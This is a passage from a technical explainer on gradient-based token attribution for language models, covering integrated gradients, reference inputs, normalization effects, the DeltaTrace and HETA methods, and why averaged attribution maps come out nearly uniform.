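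Activation functions have flat regions too. ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, where the gradient is zero but raising $x_1$ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1. A plateau is more relevant to deletion. The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays there, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero even though removing $x$ (setting it to 0) would return the output to 0. Smoother activations such as GELU have very small gradients instead of exact zeros.

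### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from the reference input to the actual input, which includes the part where the model has not yet saturated. If the reference input in the example has a margin of 0, the margin at a fraction $\alpha$ of the path is $6\alpha$. The average slope of the log-probability is then 0.115, compared with 0.0025 at the actual input. Multiplying by the contributions of 5 and 1 gives A a score of 0.576 and B a score of 0.115.

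These add up to 0.691, which is exactly the difference in log-probability between a margin of 6 and a margin of 0. This property, completeness, follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ grows, the explained score changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} S\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big) = \sum_i (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial e_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $S(e) - S(e')$, and integrating each term on the right gives that token's attribution.

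Completeness doesn't mean that each score equals the effect of removing its token. Removing A alone lowers the output by 0.311 nats and removing B alone lowers it by 0.004, for a total of 0.315. The other 0.376 nats are lost only when both tokens are removed, and integrated gradients has to divide this joint effect among the tokens. Completeness also doesn't show that the division is right, since giving every token an equal share of the 0.691 would satisfy it too.

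Software replaces the integral with a sum over $N$ steps:

$$\text{IG}_i \approx (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S}{\partial e_i}\Big|_{\,e' + \frac{k}{N}(e - e')}$$

Each step needs its own forward and backward pass. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes, gives the usual number of passes as 50 to 300. The table shows how the sum approaches the true total of 0.691 in the two-word example.

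| Steps | Sum of the scores | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.015 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39% |
| 20 | 0.618 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.676 | 2% |
| 300 | 0.686 | 0.7% |

The single-step row is ordinary gradient × input. Taking each gradient at the middle of its step reduces the five-step error to 2%, so where the gradients are taken can matter as much as the number of steps.

Real language models are much harder to integrate than this smooth curve. For OLMoE-1B-7B, the median completeness error mentioned earlier was 47% even with 200 steps. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, tried between 50 and 1,000 steps on a RoBERTa model that rates how goal-directed a text is. The error improved little beyond about 300 steps. But when they removed the highest-scored words, the change in output was almost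 the same for all step counts. An attribution map can apparently have the wrong total and still rank the words about as well, at least on that model, so a deletion test alone doesn't show whether the integral has converged.

A method can get the total exactly right without approximating the integral well. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) credits each step with the observed change in the output instead of using the gradient at that step. The changes add up to the full difference whatever the number of steps, and on Llama 3.2 1B the totals were identical with 4 and 64 steps. IG-Lens divides a prediction among layers, which it visits one after another, so each change belongs to one layer. Input tokens all change together at every step, so a version for tokens would still need gradients to divide each observed change among them, and an exact total would not make that division correct.

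### Reference inputs that do not mean absence

Completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the actual input and at a reference input, so the scores depend on the model's output at the reference. Common references are zero vectors, padding tokens, mask tokens and the average embedding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that the usual choices, such as zero vectors and arbitrary masks, lie outside the training distribution. The difference in output then reflects both the loss of the word's information and the model's response to an unfamiliar input, and the scores don't separate the two.

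BERT-type models have a mask token because their pretraining hides random words and trains the model to restore them. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) compared this token with padding by feeding a classifier sequences made up entirely of one or the other. For sequences of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding. They preferred masks because a neutral reference should give an output near zero.

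Aghababaei and colleagues reached a different conclusion. On their RoBERTa model, the mask reference had the smallest completeness error of the four they tried but consistently did worst when they deleted the highest-scored words. Zero vectors, padding and the average embedding did about equally well on deletion, and the team chose zero vectors. The two papers use different models and tasks, so they don't settle which reference is best, but they show that completeness error and deletion tests can favour different references.

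The goal of choosing a reference input that gives an output near zero also comes from work on classifiers. For generated text, the explained score is usually a log-probability, which is zero only if the model is certain of the text. At most, the reference can be required to give the model no information about the prompt.

A neutral baseline is difficult to choose for decoder-only models because ordinary next-word training never replaces words with a mask token. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest using zero vectors or padding for GPT-type models, which have no mask token. But training normally blocks attention to padding, so these models aren't trained to interpret padding tokens they can attend to. The end-of-sequence token does appear in training, but it marks the boundary between texts, so a prompt of 50 such tokens in a row is an unusual input, not a neutral one.

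*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* addresses this problem by training a diffusion language model, Steerling-8B, on masked text from the start. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, with mask tokens, and the model learns to predict the originals. A prompt with one word or every word masked therefore resembles inputs the model saw in training. A token's score is the drop in the output logit when a mask replaces it.

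This is a good argument for using the mask as a reference, but Steerling-8B is trained to infer masked words, so the score measures only the information a word adds beyond what its neighbours already suggest. A word that the context makes obvious may score close to zero. Integrated gradients would also evaluate the model at points between the word and mask embeddings, which training doesn't cover. This is presumably one reason to directly measure the effect of replacing a word with a mask. The approach also requires a model trained with masks. To explain an existing Llama or Qwen model, researchers must either fine-tune it on masked inputs, which changes the model under study, or accept an imperfect reference.

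### Paths between words

A point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and a padding token usually corresponds to no word, so gradients there describe how the model handles inputs it will never receive. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path close to real words. Starting from the input word, their method picks a nearby word from the vocabulary and adjusts any of its coordinates that fall outside the range between the current word and the reference. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the word just picked. Each coordinate has to move in one direction so that a sum of small steps can approximate the integral.

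The method beat integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of three BERT-type models and three sentiment datasets. On movie-review sentences with DistilBERT, the average distance from the path to the nearest real word fell from 0.34 to 0.23. Removing the fifth of the words it scored highest lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.31, compared with 0.25 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.11 for gradient × input. For RoBERTa on the same sentences, the improvement was negligible.

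Sinha Roy and Kundu found that the new paths could stray far from the straight line and cover it unevenly, which makes the sum a poor approximation. The median completeness error of the 2021 method ranged from 30% to 72% in most of their tests and reached 110% for BERT on long movie reviews. Their own method places evenly spaced points on the straight line and moves each to a nearby word, which reduced the errors to between 15% and 31%. It also did better than the 2021 method in most deletion tests, but they changed the reference from padding to masks at the same time, so the gain may not come from the path.

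Neither method accounts for the sentence as a whole. Every word moves toward the reference at once, so an intermediate input is a sequence of unrelated embeddings, even if each is close to a real word's. The experiments also cover only classification and extracting answers from a passage, so they don't show whether such paths help with generated text.

### Normalization

Transformers repeatedly rescale their internal vectors to a standard size. Llama and Qwen models use RMS normalization, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies by learned weights $w$:

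$$f(x) = w \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(x^2) + \epsilon}}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and prevents division by zero. If we ignore it, doubling $x$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator and leaves the output unchanged. So $f(cx) = f(x)$ for any positive $c$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives

$$x \cdot \nabla f_k(x) = 0$$

for every output entry $f_k$. The left side is gradient × input, so the method gives a total score of zero to the input of any normalization layer, however much the output depends on it. The gradient norm doesn't have this problem because a gradient can be perpendicular to $x$ and still be long.

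For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives a first entry of 0.6. This division differs from RMS normalization only by a constant factor. Suppose one token contributed (3, 0) to the vector and another contributed (0, 4).

| Contribution | Gradient × input | Same, with the length held constant | Fall after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 0) | 0.384 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, 4) | −0.384 | 0 | −0.4 |
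| Both | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Gradient × input correctly gives the second token a negative score, since that token lengthens the vector and so shrinks the first entry. But the first token's score is too low, and the scores sum to zero.

In a transformer, residual connections keep normalization from reducing gradient × input scores to zero. Each block normalizes its input, computes an update and adds the update to the unnormalized vector. In models such as Llama, the first attention block takes only normalized embeddings as input. Rescaling one token's embedding $e$ therefore changes none of that block's updates, and gradient × input assigns the token no score for its effect on them. The token's remaining score comes through the residual connection. The next block normalizes $e + u$, where $u$ is the update, and rescaling $e$ changes its share of that sum.

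How much this helps depends on the size of the update. With $e = (3, 4)$ and $u = (0, 5)$, the first entry after normalization is 0.316. Deleting $e$ while keeping $u$ would reduce it to zero, but gradient × input estimates only half of that effect, 0.158. With a larger update of (0, 50), the estimate is 92% of the true effect, and with no update it is zero. In every case, the estimate still omits the word's effect through the first block. GPT-2 differs slightly because it adds a position vector to the word embedding before the first normalization, so rescaling the word embedding alone does change the first block's input.

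Normalization also affects integrated gradients from a zero reference, whose path scales each embedding from zero to its full size. If an embedding's root mean square is 0.02 and $\epsilon$ is 0.000001, the normalized vector reaches 71% of its final size within the first twentieth of the path and 97% within the first fifth. Twenty equal steps, with each gradient taken at the end of its step, recover 51% of the change. This could be one reason why completeness errors are so large in language models, and why adding evenly spaced steps reduces them slowly.

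Other methods change the backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each operation under rules that roughly preserve the total. AttnLRP, a version designed for transformers, passes relevance through normalization layers unchanged, which treats the length as a constant, as in the third column of the table above. The scores still total 0.6, and the first token receives full credit, but the second token scores zero even though removing it would raise the output to 1. For the softmax in attention, AttnLRP still uses a linear approximation at the real input, so attention weights close to 0 or 1 pass very little relevance back to the words that determined them.

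### DeltaTrace

Liang and colleagues' method, DeltaTrace, replaces the derivatives themselves. It runs the model twice on the same finished response, first with the original prompt and then with end-of-sequence tokens in place of the prompt tokens under study. It scores each run by the response's summed log-probability and divides the difference between the two scores among the replaced tokens.

A derivative is the slope of a tangent, which touches a curve at one point. DeltaTrace uses the slope of a secant, the straight line through two points on the curve. If an activation has input $a$ and output $h$, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark the original and masked runs, the slope is

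$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

In the two-word example, masking A lowers the margin from 6 to 1. The secant slope is 0.311 / 5 = 0.062, and multiplying it by A's contribution of 5 gives the measured loss of 0.311. The same calculation applies to the saturated attention example, with a slope of 0.053 in place of 0.0025.

Operations with several changing inputs need a rule for sharing the change. Attention multiplies a matrix of weights $P$ by a matrix of values $V$, and both differ between the runs. DeltaTrace writes the change in the output as

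$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

where the bars mark averages over the two runs. This splits the joint effect of the two changes equally. Similar formulas cover softmax and RMS normalization. One backward pass multiplies the slopes together, and each token's score is the dot product of its final slope with the change in its embedding. Since every operation preserves the total, the scores add up to the measured difference exactly, with no path to choose and no steps to count. The scores have signs, so a token can count against the response.

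The equal split is a convention, though. If an output is the product of two inputs that rise from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 3, each input gets a score of 3, but masking either one alone would lower the output from 6 to 0. Like integrated gradients, DeltaTrace explains the effect of masking all the tokens together, so its scores need not match the effects of masking them one at a time. It also still has the problem of the reference, because in the second run the model receives a prompt full of end-of-sequence tokens.

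Liang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. They compared it with AttnLRP and with FlashTrace, which follows importance back through the generated text. The table gives results for seven of the tasks. In the first three, the model must find the numbers belonging to 2, 4 or 8 keys hidden in a long text, and in the fourth it must find 8 values of a single key. Lower RISE and MAS scores are better.

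| Task | RISE: FlashTrace | RISE: AttnLRP | RISE: DeltaTrace | MAS: FlashTrace | MAS: AttnLRP | MAS: DeltaTrace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.196 | 0.072 | 0.163 | 0.326 | 0.118 |
| 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.263 | 0.145 | 0.194 | 0.451 | 0.201 |
| 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.429 | 0.427 | 0.602 | 0.605 |
| 8 values | 0.183 | 0.285 | 0.116 | 0.248 | 0.475 | 0.172 |
| HotpotQA | 0.033 | 0.155 | 0.028 | 0.128 | 0.249 | 0.100 |
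| MATH | 0.349 | 0.368 | 0.232 | 0.446 | 0.524 | 0.332 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.286 | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.458 | 0.155 |

Among seven methods, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. It lost only on the tasks with several keys, and by wider margins as the number of keys increased. With 8 keys, even AttnLRP did better on both measures. On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, FlashTrace again had a lower RISE than DeltaTrace on all three tasks with several keys.

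The deletion results need some discounting because the test closely resembles DeltaTrace. Both replace prompt tokens with end-of-sequence tokens and measure the summed log-probability of the same response. The test starts and ends with the two runs that DeltaTrace compares, so DeltaTrace's scores add up exactly to the total fall that the test traces in 20 stages. AttnLRP's scores don't take the replacement token into account, so a deletion test with a different replacement would be a fairer comparison. None of the seven methods is a random attribution, so the results also don't show how much of the performance an arbitrary ranking would achieve.

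Liang and colleagues also ran a less circular kind of test, which measures how much of the annotated evidence appears among the highest-scored parts of the prompt. On four tasks that follow a variable through a chain of assignments, DeltaTrace recovered 88% on average, AttnLRP 79% and FlashTrace 77%. DeltaTrace also recovered the most on the tasks with several keys, including those where another method beat it on the deletion test. With 4 keys, for instance, it recovered 47% of the evidence and FlashTrace recovered 40%. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts in 87.5% of cases and DeltaTrace in 85.4%, a difference of one example out of 48.

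On 16 examples, the method took about as long as FlashTrace's fastest setting (11.4 seconds in total, against 12.2) and used less memory.

### HETA and the use of curvature

Pramanik and colleagues try to recover the missing influence from second derivatives. A gradient describes a function's slope, and the Hessian, the table of all its second derivatives, describes how the slope changes. If the slope is zero but the function curves, a larger step will still change the output. HETA combines this curvature with two other quantities to score token $i$:

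$$\text{HETA}_i = M_i\,(\beta\, C_i + \gamma\, K_i)$$

The weight $M_i$ comes from attention and value vectors and is zero for tokens that cannot reach the output. $C_i$ estimates the size of token $i$'s part of the Hessian of the log-probability. $K_i$ uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much masking token $i$ changes the next-token distribution. The default setting gives $\beta$ and $\gamma$ equal weight.

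Using curvature is hardest to justify in the flat regions that motivate it. On the plateau of $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the second and all higher derivatives are zero, so only the masking term captures the drop in output from removing $x$. The paper's ReLU example is flat in the same way. In smooth saturation, the curvature is small for the same reason as the slope. For the log-probability at a margin of 6, the slope is 0.00247 and the curvature is almost the same size. Using both to predict the effect of removing A gives 0.043 nats, which is closer than the 0.012 from the slope alone but still only a seventh of the true 0.311.

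HETA's formal result doesn't close this gap. It expresses the gradient's error exactly in terms of the Hessian at some unspecified point between the masked input and the real one, but HETA computes the Hessian at the real input, where the function may be flat. According to a remark in the appendix, curvature terms are least needed in flat directions because the gradient's error may be small there. That holds if the function is flat all the way to the masked input, but under saturation it isn't.

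Curvature helped somewhat in the experiments, where replacing it with squared gradients on GPT-J lowered a deletion score from 0.61 to 0.52 (higher is better). Tests that removed parts of the method suggest that masking matters at least as much. Averaged over four models, the top five tokens included annotated evidence in 86% of cases with the full method, 77% without curvature and 73% without masking. Used alone, curvature scored slightly higher on the paper's main faithfulness measure, while masking gave more stable maps and agreed better with the annotations. None of these tests measured saturated tokens separately, so they can't show whether curvature helps where gradients fail.

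HETA's lead over other methods depends heavily on the measure. With GPT-J on a test of long-distance word relationships, HETA scores 10.3 on Soft-NC and integrated gradients scores 1.87. Soft-NC measures how far the output distribution shifts after perturbing the input according to the attribution scores, which resembles HETA's own masking term. On ordinary deletion with the same model and data, HETA scores 0.60, the runner-up GiLOT 0.59, and integrated gradients 0.52, again without a random attribution for comparison. Another of the paper's measures subtracts the share of attribution on irrelevant text from the share on annotated evidence. This difference cannot exceed 1 for non-negative scores that sum to one, but the paper reports values up to 5.10 for HETA.

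## Why summed maps can come out nearly uniform

A summed map can give almost the same score to every input token even when the step maps are accurate. This can happen for three reasons, which call for different remedies: different output tokens depend on different inputs, vector norms keep noise that should cancel, or every step map contains the same large component.

### Outputs that depend on different inputs

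Suppose a model reads three words and writes three words, each of which depends mainly on one word of the prompt.

| Output | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The average is exactly uniform. It is correct for the text as a whole, which depends equally on the three words, but it gives no information about any single output word.

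In a long response, the same averaging hides inputs that matter in only a few steps. A name that scores 0.5 in two of 100 steps and 0.005 in the rest averages about 0.015, the same as a comma that scores 0.015 in every step.

Ikhwantri, Yamada and Tokunaga (2024) ran into this problem with BART, an encoder-decoder model, in *Analyzing Interpretability of Summarization Model with Eye-gaze Information*. They used recordings of people's eye movements during summary writing, from an existing dataset for the short texts and from their own sessions for the long ones. They fed the people's summaries to the model by fixed-response scoring. For each source word, they took either the mean or the maximum of the gradient norms across all steps. The table shows how well the results correlated with the number of times people's eyes rested on each word.

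| Model | Short texts, mean | Short texts, maximum | Long texts, mean | Long texts, maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained BART | −0.09 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuned BART | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| DistilBART | 0.09 | 0.32 | −0.01 | 0.22 |

Random scores reached 0.11 on the short texts and 0.05 on the long ones, so several of the averaged maps did no better than chance. Ikhwantri and colleagues attribute this to the mean, which lowers the scores of words that matter in only a few steps. This doesn't fully explain the result, because averaging did much less damage to attention weights from the same models. For pretrained BART on the short texts, attention scored 0.48 with the mean and 0.42 with the maximum. Something specific to gradients, such as noise, probably contributed. The experiment used only nine source texts. It also measures plausibility, meaning agreement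 with the words people look at, and a summarization model need not rely on those words.

### Measuring flatness

To measure how flat a map is, divide each score by the total to get shares $p_i$, then compute their entropy and divide it by its maximum, which is $\ln n$ for $n$ tokens:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n} \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Normalized entropy is 1 for a uniform map and 0 if one token holds all the attribution. In the three-word example, it is 0.58 for each step map and 1 for the average map.

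The Dutch translation of "The teacher loses her job" is a less extreme case from a real encoder-decoder model. Over the five source words, the step maps have an average entropy of 0.89, and the averaged map has an entropy of 0.97. The highest-scoring word gets 42% of the attribution in a typical step map but only 25% in the averaged map. An equal share would be 20%. Most of the flatness was therefore already present in the step maps before averaging.

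For long prompts, entropy alone is a poor guide to how uniform a map is. If one of 1,000 tokens holds 10% of the attribution and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is still 0.95, although that token scores 111 times as high as any other. The share held by the top few tokens shows this concentration directly. Comparing the map with random scores also helps. Scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for 160 tokens have an entropy of about 0.96, so a map of that length with a similar value is no flatter than random scores.

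Dividing every score by the same number changes neither measure. Heatmap software often stretches the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which can change both measures greatly. For example, the nearly uniform map (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) has an entropy of 0.9999, but stretching turns it into (1, 0, 0), which has an entropy of 0 and looks sharply peaked on a screen.

Entropy is defined only for shares that are not negative, so with signed scores we must also choose whether to take absolute values before or after averaging over steps. Suppose the scores at every step include random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and one token has a true score of 1 throughout a 100-step response. If we average first, that token gets about 1 and a token with no influence gets about 0.08. If we take absolute values first, they get about 1.17 and 0.80. The second map is much flatter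 because the noise can no longer cancel across steps.

To avoid losing the signs of the attributions, *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) groups integrated gradients by segment of a reasoning text. It gives each segment one score for attribution strength and another for how consistently its tokens' attributions have the same sign.

### Norms keep noise

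Part of a gradient is noise that changes between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad tries to average this noise out. The gradient norm squares every entry, so positive and negative noise cannot cancel.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, with noise of 0.05 in each. The noise alone gives every token a norm of $0.05 \times \sqrt{4096} = 3.2$. If one token also has a signal of length 1, at right angles to the noise, its norm is $\sqrt{3.2^2 + 1^2} = 3.35$, which is only 5% higher than the rest.

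The order of the tokens can still be right. Random noise of this size makes the norms vary by only about 0.035 from token to token, so a lead of 0.15 is usually enough to put the informative token first. But if the signal appears in only one of 100 steps, averaging over them shrinks the lead to 0.0015 while the averaged noise varies by about 0.0035, so the informative token no longer reliably ranks first.

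Adding the gradients before taking the norm lets some of the noise cancel. If the signal points the same way in all 100 steps, it grows to a length of 100, while independent noise grows only to 32. The norm is then 105 for a token with both signal and noise, and 32 for a token with only noise. But if the signal changes direction from step to step, it cancels along with the noise.

Gradient × input keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the token's embedding, and this part typically includes just 1/64 of the noise's length. A signal along the embedding would be 20 times as large as the remaining noise, but a signal in an unrelated direction would mostly disappear. Software that takes the length of the elementwise products instead of their sum loses this benefit because it keeps noise from every dimension.

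### Components that every step shares

We can write the step map for output token $t$ as $c + d_t$, where $c$ is the same at every step and $d_t$ varies by step. Averaging the maps over steps leaves $c$ unchanged. If the $d_t$ terms are concentrated on different inputs, their average shrinks as more steps are included, so the averaged map gets closer to $c$.

The result is flat if $c$ is spread evenly over the prompt, but if $c$ is concentrated, a few tokens unrelated to the answer dominate the map. Suppose a beginning-of-text marker receives 0.6 of the attribution in every step map, and the three words from the earlier example share the other 0.4 in the same proportions as before. The average is 0.6 for the marker and 0.13 for each word. Its entropy is 0.80, which makes the map look more selective than an entropy of 1 would, but the three words still have equal scores.

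Common words, punctuation and the fixed labels of a chat template can all contribute to $c$. So can attention sinks, which are tokens that receive heavy attention regardless of their content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which introduced the term, found that in texts of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first in all but the bottom two layers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of attention heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found more sinks later in the text, especially in the middle layers.

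Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to assign weight to some tokens even when none of them hold useful information. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, so attention to the first token adds little to the head's output.

Heavy attention doesn't guarantee a high gradient score, though. A value vector's gradient scales with its attention weight, so a sink with a weight of 0.6 receives 60% of the gradient that a head passes to value vectors, however small its own value vector is. But the sink's hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, have unusually large magnitudes, and normalization divides the gradient by that magnitude. Which effect is larger in a given model can only be determined by measurement.

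In an example from *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), LLaMA 3.2 1B predicts that someone is a "liberal". The plain gradient norm highlights "Columbia" in the prompt, whereas integrated gradients from a zero reference gives very high scores to the first few tokens.

Liu and colleagues found that near the zero reference, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, with scores falling roughly exponentially with position. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. They attribute the high scores on the earliest tokens to attention sinks. Normalization could explain why the gradients near the zero reference are so large, because it concentrates the change there. They did not compare models with and without sinks, so the example is clearer evidence that the early part of the path distorts the map than of what causes the distortion.

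Replacement tokens can become sinks too, so Liu and colleagues avoided beginning- and end-of-sequence tokens in their deletion tests. The same concern applies to DeltaTrace's reference prompts and Walker and Ewetz's deletion test, which both use end-of-sequence tokens.

### Telling the causes apart

Comparing the average entropy of the step maps with the entropy of their average can help show why a summed map is nearly uniform. A large gap means the steps favour different inputs. If both entropies are high, the individual maps were already flat.

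| Cause | Single step maps | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs depend on different inputs | Peaks in different places | Explain a shorter part of the output |
| Norms keep noise | Already flat, with small differences | Use dot products, or add gradients before taking the norm |
| Shared component | The same high scores at every step, or an even background | Set those tokens aside and measure the rest again |

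The causes can occur together. A map may also be flat because the model uses its input evenly, and testing this requires changing the input and measuring the response. In decoder-only models, the generated prefix can carry most of the influence, leaving little direct attribution for the prompt.

### Evidence from T5 and from movie reviews

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) published the closest figures for T5, another encoder-decoder model, in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* They took the gradient of an output token's logit and summed the absolute values of its entries. Outputs were at most two tokens long, so there was little to average. The prompts contained a test sentence, field labels such as "ANSWER:" and a statement of the correct answer. The table gives the average score of tokens in the test sentence as a percentage of the average for the rest of the prompt.

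| Model | Average of five tasks | Commonsense questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5, 770 million parameters | 70% | 90% |
| Flan-T5, 770 million parameters | 36% | 59% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 25% | 33% |
| GPT-JT, 6 billion parameters | 24% | 28% |

T5 comes closest to equal scores, but the scores are averages over groups of tokens, and individual tokens within a group may differ widely. Flan-T5 has the same design and size as T5 but was trained further on instructions, and its ratio is about half of T5's. Training therefore seems to matter more here than the encoder-decoder design. Plain T5 was trained mainly to fill gaps in text, so it may not have been doing the task.

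Another T5 model gave maps with visible structure. In *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2023) trained T5 to output a single label token that identifies whether a person or a particular language model wrote a passage. They applied integrated gradients with 100 steps and padding as the reference, and reported substantial scores on clauses and repeated verbs. They judged the maps by eye, so the result depends partly on how the display scaled its colours.

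*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* provides stronger evidence that gradient maps need not be flat. One of its tests keeps each word of a movie review with a probability equal to the word's attribution score, so the expected number of retained words is the sum of the scores. With Llama 3.1 8B, this expected number was 21 for the gradient norm, 19 for gradient × input, 18 for integrated gradients and 80 for random scores.

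The model answered each review with a single word, "Positive" or "Negative", so these maps were not summed over long outputs. The counts also depend on how the scores were scaled to the range from 0 to 1. In the noise example, with 100 tokens, dividing every norm by the largest would retain more than 95 tokens, while rescaling the norms so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1 would retain about 37. That is fewer than the 50 expected from random scores between 0 and 1, even though the original norms are almost equal. A low count therefore doesn't prove that a few tokens hold most of the attribution.

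The paper's own gradient method, Grad-ELLM, retained 62 words. It replaces attention's softmax weights with more even ones because the softmax would make its maps sparser. Flat maps therefore result from the model, the output and the processing together, not from gradients alone.

### Remedies and their costs

Keeping the step maps separate avoids averaging, but the computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the output, both for plain gradients and for Pramanik and colleagues' HETA method. A reader also has to make sense of hundreds of maps, each noisier than a good average. When Ikhwantri and colleagues compared pretrained BART's step maps with people's eye movements as they wrote each word, the correlation on the short texts was only 0.07 for single source words, but 0.43 for whole source sentences.

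Taking the maximum over steps preserves brief peaks and needs no extra gradients once the step maps exist. However, it ranks a token that scores 0.5 once above a token that scores 0.2 in all 100 steps. It also gives high scores to tokens with one unusually noisy step, which is more likely in longer responses.

Explaining a sentence or phrase of the output is a compromise. Walker and Ewetz compute the full table of token scores, then average the scores for each pair of sentences to show how much one influenced the other. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence through long conversations with AI agents, also scores sentences, partly to reduce noise from punctuation and common tokens. Sentence-level scores can't show which word in a sentence mattered.

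A comparable change helped in choosing reasoning texts for training. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) scored 500 long responses by their log-probabilities. Connecting phrases made up 42% of the score when log-probabilities were averaged over the whole response, and 19% when each reasoning step was scored separately. These scores concern the output text, so they support using shorter spans for attribution only by analogy.

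Tokens that seem uninformative can also be left out of the map, as Admoni and colleagues do with punctuation and formatting marks. But models sometimes depend on these tokens, and a map without them would hide that. When Chen and colleagues removed all punctuation from the input, a measure of their detector's accuracy fell by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Deleting the scores of attention sinks carries a similar risk. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* reports that removing the first tokens badly damages a model's performance, so a high score there can be faithful even though it doesn't explain a particular answer. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that treats sinks as a way for a head to do nothing, and a recent analysis that finds global information in them. It is safer to report the sink's share separately and then rescale the rest.

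DeltaTrace lets the user hold the template and other chosen tokens fixed in both runs. Liang and colleagues explain that these tokens score zero because their embeddings don't change, so the remaining tokens account for the whole measured difference. Integrated gradients can do the same if the reference keeps the real embeddings at those positions. The map then shows only the effect of the tokens that vary.

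Subtracting the response's average map from each step map removes whatever the steps share. In the three-word example, the first row becomes (0.47, −0.23, −0.23), which shows what distinguishes that output word from the others. But an instruction such as "Answer in French" may influence every word, and the subtraction removes its score too. The adjusted scores for each input token also add up to zero across the steps, so they can't produce a map of the whole response. A whole-response map requires subtracting an average from other prompts instead, which exists only for parts that recur, such as template labels and the first token.

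## Influence that passes through generated text

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, much of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through the reasoning. Suppose the prompt is "Ann buys 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2 pens. How many are left?" and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10". Fixed-response scoring explains the final "10" with the written "12" already in the model's input, so the model can get 10 from 12 and 2 without using the 3 or the 4. If we changed the 3 in the prompt to 5 and kept the response, the probability of "10" might barely change, even though the model would write 20 and then 18 if it generated a new response.

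Gradient attribution measures the prompt's influence only with the response held fixed. The model looks up the embedding of a generated token, such as "12", in a table. The entry is the same for every prompt, so no gradient flows from that embedding back to the prompt. In a decoder-only model, some gradient reaches the prompt through the hidden states at the position of "12", because attention mixes information from the prompt into them. But this gradient cannot include the prompt's effect on which token the model wrote there, because the choice between tokens is discrete.

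### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a prompt token on a later output token is its effect while the prefix stays as written. The total effect also includes whatever the prompt token changes in the prefix. For a response of two tokens, the probability of $y_2$ given only the prompt is a sum over every possible $y_1$:

$$P(y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid x)\, p(y_2 \mid y_1, x)$$

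The product rule splits its gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla P(y_2 \mid x) = \underbrace{\sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid x)\, \nabla p(y_2 \mid y_1, x)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{y_1} p(y_2 \mid y_1, x)\, \nabla p(y_1 \mid x)}_{\text{through } y_1}$$

The step map for $y_2$ contains only one term of the direct part, the term for the $y_1$ that the model generated. It contains none of the part that passes through $y_1$.

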